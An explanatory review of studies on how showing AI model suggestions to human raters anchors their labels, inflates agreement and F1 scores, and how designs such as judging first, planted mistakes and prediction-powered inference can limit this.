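Schroeder and colleagues tested model suggestions on a task with no clear right answers, collecting more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community help during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt with whichever of 20 topics applied. One group had no help. Three other groups each saw GPT-4's labels in a different format, either as a line of text, as text that credited AI, or as highlighted options on the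 answer form.

The researchers measured what share of the model's labels the raters had also given.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions, three layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Given by at least three of five raters | 40% | 81–87% |
| Given by at least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| Given by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |

Highlighting the labels in advance produced the 38%. Text suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weaker effect, with 65% of its labels winning a majority.

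Assisted raters took longer than unassisted ones, by 12 seconds with highlighted labels and by 24 or 25 seconds with text. They also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions for every excerpt, which could explain the 12 seconds but probably not all of the 24 or 25. Assisted raters felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Their failure rate on check questions did not change significantly, but nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on those questions, so they could reveal only serious misunderstandings.

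Some of the rise in overlap may be an improvement, if the suggestions reminded raters of topics they would have overlooked on the long list. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from reminders and how much from anchoring.

Either way, the suggestions changed the findings. Without suggestions, a majority of raters agreed on only four excerpts that the person based health decisions on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. With text suggestions, a majority agreed on 19, tying it for second place. The paper's appendix lists only 12 uses of this label by GPT-4, so either raters began applying it to excerpts where GPT-4 had not suggested it, or one of the counts is wrong.

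### Grading a model with labels it suggested

Developers often test a labelling model by comparing its labels with people's. The usual measure for each label is the F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that people also chose, recall is the share of people's uses that the model also chose, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means the people's labels and the model's labels are identical. If the people saw the model's labels before choosing their own, the test becomes circular, because the model's labels may have influenced theirs.

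Suppose a model labels ten answers as unsafe. Raters working alone also label ten, but only five answers are on both lists. Raters who see the model's labels accept three of the five suggestions they would have rejected on their own, and overlook two of the five unsafe answers that the model missed.

| | Raters alone | Raters with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by both | 5 | 8 |
| Labelled by the model only | 5 | 2 |
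| Labelled by raters only | 5 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The model's score has risen by half even though its labels have not changed. The score would be 0.76 whether the raters were right to accept the three suggestions or had been right the first time.

In Schroeder and colleagues' data, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

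Using suggestions from a different model than the one being tested would only partly solve the problem. Llama's and GPT-4's labels agreed more with each other (average F1 score of 0.62) than either model's labels did with those of unassisted people. Suggestions from Llama would therefore also pull raters towards many of GPT-4's answers.

### Why agreement rises by itself

Agreement between raters, which researchers often use as a sign of quality, also goes up when everyone sees the same suggestion. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers so unclear that each rater would pick yes or no at random. Working alone, they would agree on about 50, and kappa would be 0. Now suppose a model suggests a label for each answer, also at random, and each rater independently follows it 80% of the time. Both would follow it on about 64 answers and both would reject it on about 4, so they would agree on about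 68. Kappa would rise to about 0.36, even though the labels would contain no more information than before.

The errors also become harder to remove. *Bias in the Loop* cites research that found more systematic mistakes in labels that began as a model's suggestions than in labels people made alone. A majority vote can correct mistakes when raters make different ones, but not when most of them accept the same wrong suggestion.

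Reviewers of an automated judge showed a similar pattern in *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers. Before seeing the judge's rulings, they agreed with 92.9% of them (kappa 0.70). After seeing rulings, they agreed with 96.3% (kappa 0.85), though this figure may include rulings from a second judge. At that stage, two reviewers agreed with each other 94.0% of the time. The judge's higher agreement rate may not mean it is more reliable than a second reviewer, because the reviewers had seen its answers first.

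### Errors marked in advance in translations

Suggestions seem more useful for evaluating translations, where much of the work is searching for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors in English–German translations. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. Other raters did the same task, called Error Span Annotation, without GPT-4's marks.

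| | No help | Errors marked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged translations that scored below the original | 86% | 76% |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but mainly because GPT-4 supplied most of the marks, averaging 1.51 per segment on its own. The time per segment, which determines the cost, fell by only 10%.

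The results on planted errors suggest that raters did not accept the model's marks blindly. The researchers damaged some translations, for example by making a sentence end in "squirrels are never", and kept the model from marking the damage. Assisted raters still found it more often than unassisted ones. They also became warier, accepting 84% of the model's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after. But an error like the squirrel example is much easier to spot than a subtle mistranslation, and the test did not measure how often raters kept marks on correctly translated words.

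Higher agreement is weak evidence that assistance improved the scores, since raters started from the same marks. Assisted scores matched an earlier expert evaluation more closely than unassisted scores did, which is stronger evidence because those experts had not seen GPT-4's marks. Zouhar and colleagues also estimate that about 2,000 assisted annotations rank the systems as reliably as 2,500 unassisted ones.

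They warn, however, that the method may favour systems built on the same model that marks the errors. The assisted raters ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first, and it also came first when systems were ranked by GPT-4's own error marks. If a model misses a type of mistake when checking a translation, it may well make that mistake when translating, and the mistake will then go unmarked. Using two different models to mark errors could reduce this bias.

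Developers could save more by skipping translations in which the model finds no errors, about 24% of the total. Raters had added no marks to 88% of these. When the researchers gave every translation in this group a perfect score, the order of only one pair of systems changed. Some raters may have added nothing because the model had marked no errors, so developers should have people check a sample of the skipped translations without telling them what the model found.

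### Checking facts with evidence or with verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the kinds of help most carefully, in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini chatbot replies and had trained raters determine which were accurate. They built a fact-checking model that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own, the model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an average crowdworker.

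The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the model was least confident about, of which it got only 60.5% right. Separate groups of crowdworkers checked the sentences with either no help or one of nine kinds of help.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
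| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Showing raters everything helped them most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing only the evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters could still use the quotations when the model was wrong, perhaps because a wrong verdict can rest on good quotations.

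The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same across all 1,918 sentences, showing raters everything would raise accuracy by about 11 points, and showing them only the evidence would raise it by about 7. But with a model that accurate, the developer could get better results by using its verdicts without raters.

Showing raters arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate" neither helped nor misled them much. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored these arguments because they were twice as long as any other kind of help. Every kind of help slowed raters down. A bonus for accuracy, equal to an hour's pay, did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts.

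In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%. Showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference to accuracy, and showing them everything, including the model's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Help that works for beginners may need to change as they improve.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on 122 such questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the figures fit that description only loosely, because people did no worse with help on the questions the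 model got wrong. The researchers found more direct evidence when they read individual cases, in which participants favoured the first suggestion and dismissed the second even when the second was correct.

Model suggestions can also help experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a model's help, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. The citations may not have caused all of these differences, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely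 to say the source supported it.

Legal reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of an assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. Written critiques have had more limited success. Jain and colleagues cite research in which CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

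### Who notices a wrong suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. They were shown a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

People rejected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell. They rejected only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counted as a valid value. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so this low rate may reflect how hard the rules were rather than anchoring.

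Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion without making them better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

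People who had expressed a negative view of AI in an earlier survey were more accurate than those with a positive view. Their advantage may have depended on the high share of wrong suggestions, four of the seven scored, so the result doesn't show that a developer should recruit sceptics. Suppose a sceptic accepts 80% of correct suggestions and catches 70% of wrong ones, while a trusting rater accepts 90% and catches 50%. In this experiment, the sceptic would be right 74% of the time and the trusting rater 67%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the sceptic would be right 79% of the time and the trusting rater 86%.

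### Judging first and seeing the suggestion afterwards

Hiding the suggestion until the rater has answered can limit anchoring. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from the University of New Hampshire, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's verdict before answering usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The essay adds that some developers feed people's corrections back into an automated judge as examples. If the judge's scores influenced those corrections, the judge learns partly from its own scores.

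*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled speakers' attributes from what they said, revealed the model's labels only after raters had given their own. The model caught some cases people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests the speaker is vegetarian. An expert then reviewed the labels on which people and the model disagreed.

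This method finds oversights with little effort, but it cannot find mistakes that people and the model share. It also brings back the circularity, because on a yes-or-no label, every human answer the expert changes will then match the model's. A developer should therefore grade the model against people's first answers or have the expert also review some labels on which people and the model agreed.

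Judging first can also make people too reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten datasets in which the model was right 77% of the time. When the model correctly disagreed with a person's initial answer, the person switched to the model's answer only 34% of the time. In an alternative method, a person and a model answered separately, and a second person, also working independently, settled any disagreement. The second person sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right. People who received advice were better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, but those were less common than correct ones, so the tiebreaker method was more accurate overall. It requires a second human judgment, but only when the first person and the model disagree.

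### Planted mistakes and unassisted samples

If raters have to see suggestions first, a designer can plant some wrong ones and measure how often raters accept them. Five planted mistakes for each of 60 raters give 300 answers, enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about six percentage points. The planted mistakes should resemble the model's real ones, and some raters should judge the same items without suggestions to show how many errors people make on their own. Planting many mistakes would distort the measurement, because raters would learn to trust the model less than its accuracy warrants.

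A designer can measure the full effect of model suggestions, not just the effect of wrong ones, by having people label a random sample of outputs without them. If raters label 6% of outputs "unsafe" without suggestions and 11% with them, the suggestions have changed how raters interpret the label or helped them find cases they had overlooked. An expert can examine the difference to judge which. The unassisted labels should come from people who have not yet worked with the suggestions, since someone who has seen hundreds may keep applying the model's standard.

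These labels are also the right ones for grading the model. A few hundred outputs may be enough for common labels, but a usable F1 score would require thousands for the label that a majority of raters gave to only four of 200 conversation excerpts.

### Combining separate labels statistically

A developer can also keep people and the model apart and combine their labels afterwards. In prediction-powered inference, the model labels everything, people label a random sample without help, and the difference in the sample corrects the total:

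estimate = model's rate overall + (people's rate in the sample − model's rate in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 12% of 10,000 answers as unsafe. In a random sample of 500, it flags 65 (13%) and people flag 45 (9%). The estimate for all the answers is 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%. If people and the model both flagged 43 of the sampled answers, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Getting the same precision from people alone would take nearly 900 labels.

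This works only if the raters don't see the model's suggestions. If they had seen its labels and accepted half of its 22 extra flags, they would have flagged 56 answers, and the estimate would have risen to 10.2%.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested corrections of this kind on opinions in news sentences, hate speech in comments and types of protest. They estimated how rates differed between groups, such as left-leaning and centrist news outlets. A version that learned from the human sample how to adjust the model's probabilities had errors 8% to 21% smaller than those from the human sample alone, for all three models tested. Keeping the model's probability for each label worked better than keeping only its most likely label, because the label alone treats a 55% probability of "opinion" the same as a 99% probability.

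Correction does not always reduce error when the sample of human labels is small. For the protest data, the models' uncorrected labels gave smaller errors than this corrected version, because the models were only slightly biased and using 450 human labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias. For the news sentences, however, correction reduced the error from one model's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3. A developer needs human labels to find out whether correction would help.

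Prediction-powered inference corrects averages but not individual labels. To improve those, a developer can use the model's label when the model is confident and send the remaining outputs to people. Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% this way, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the model's evidence. But they chose the confidence cut-off using the same data on which they measured accuracy, and the raters who saw evidence may have had more practice. In the later round, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

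The method works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues gained just 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence hardly distinguished those questions from the others. On tests of deception, its confidence predicted whether the model was right no better than chance.
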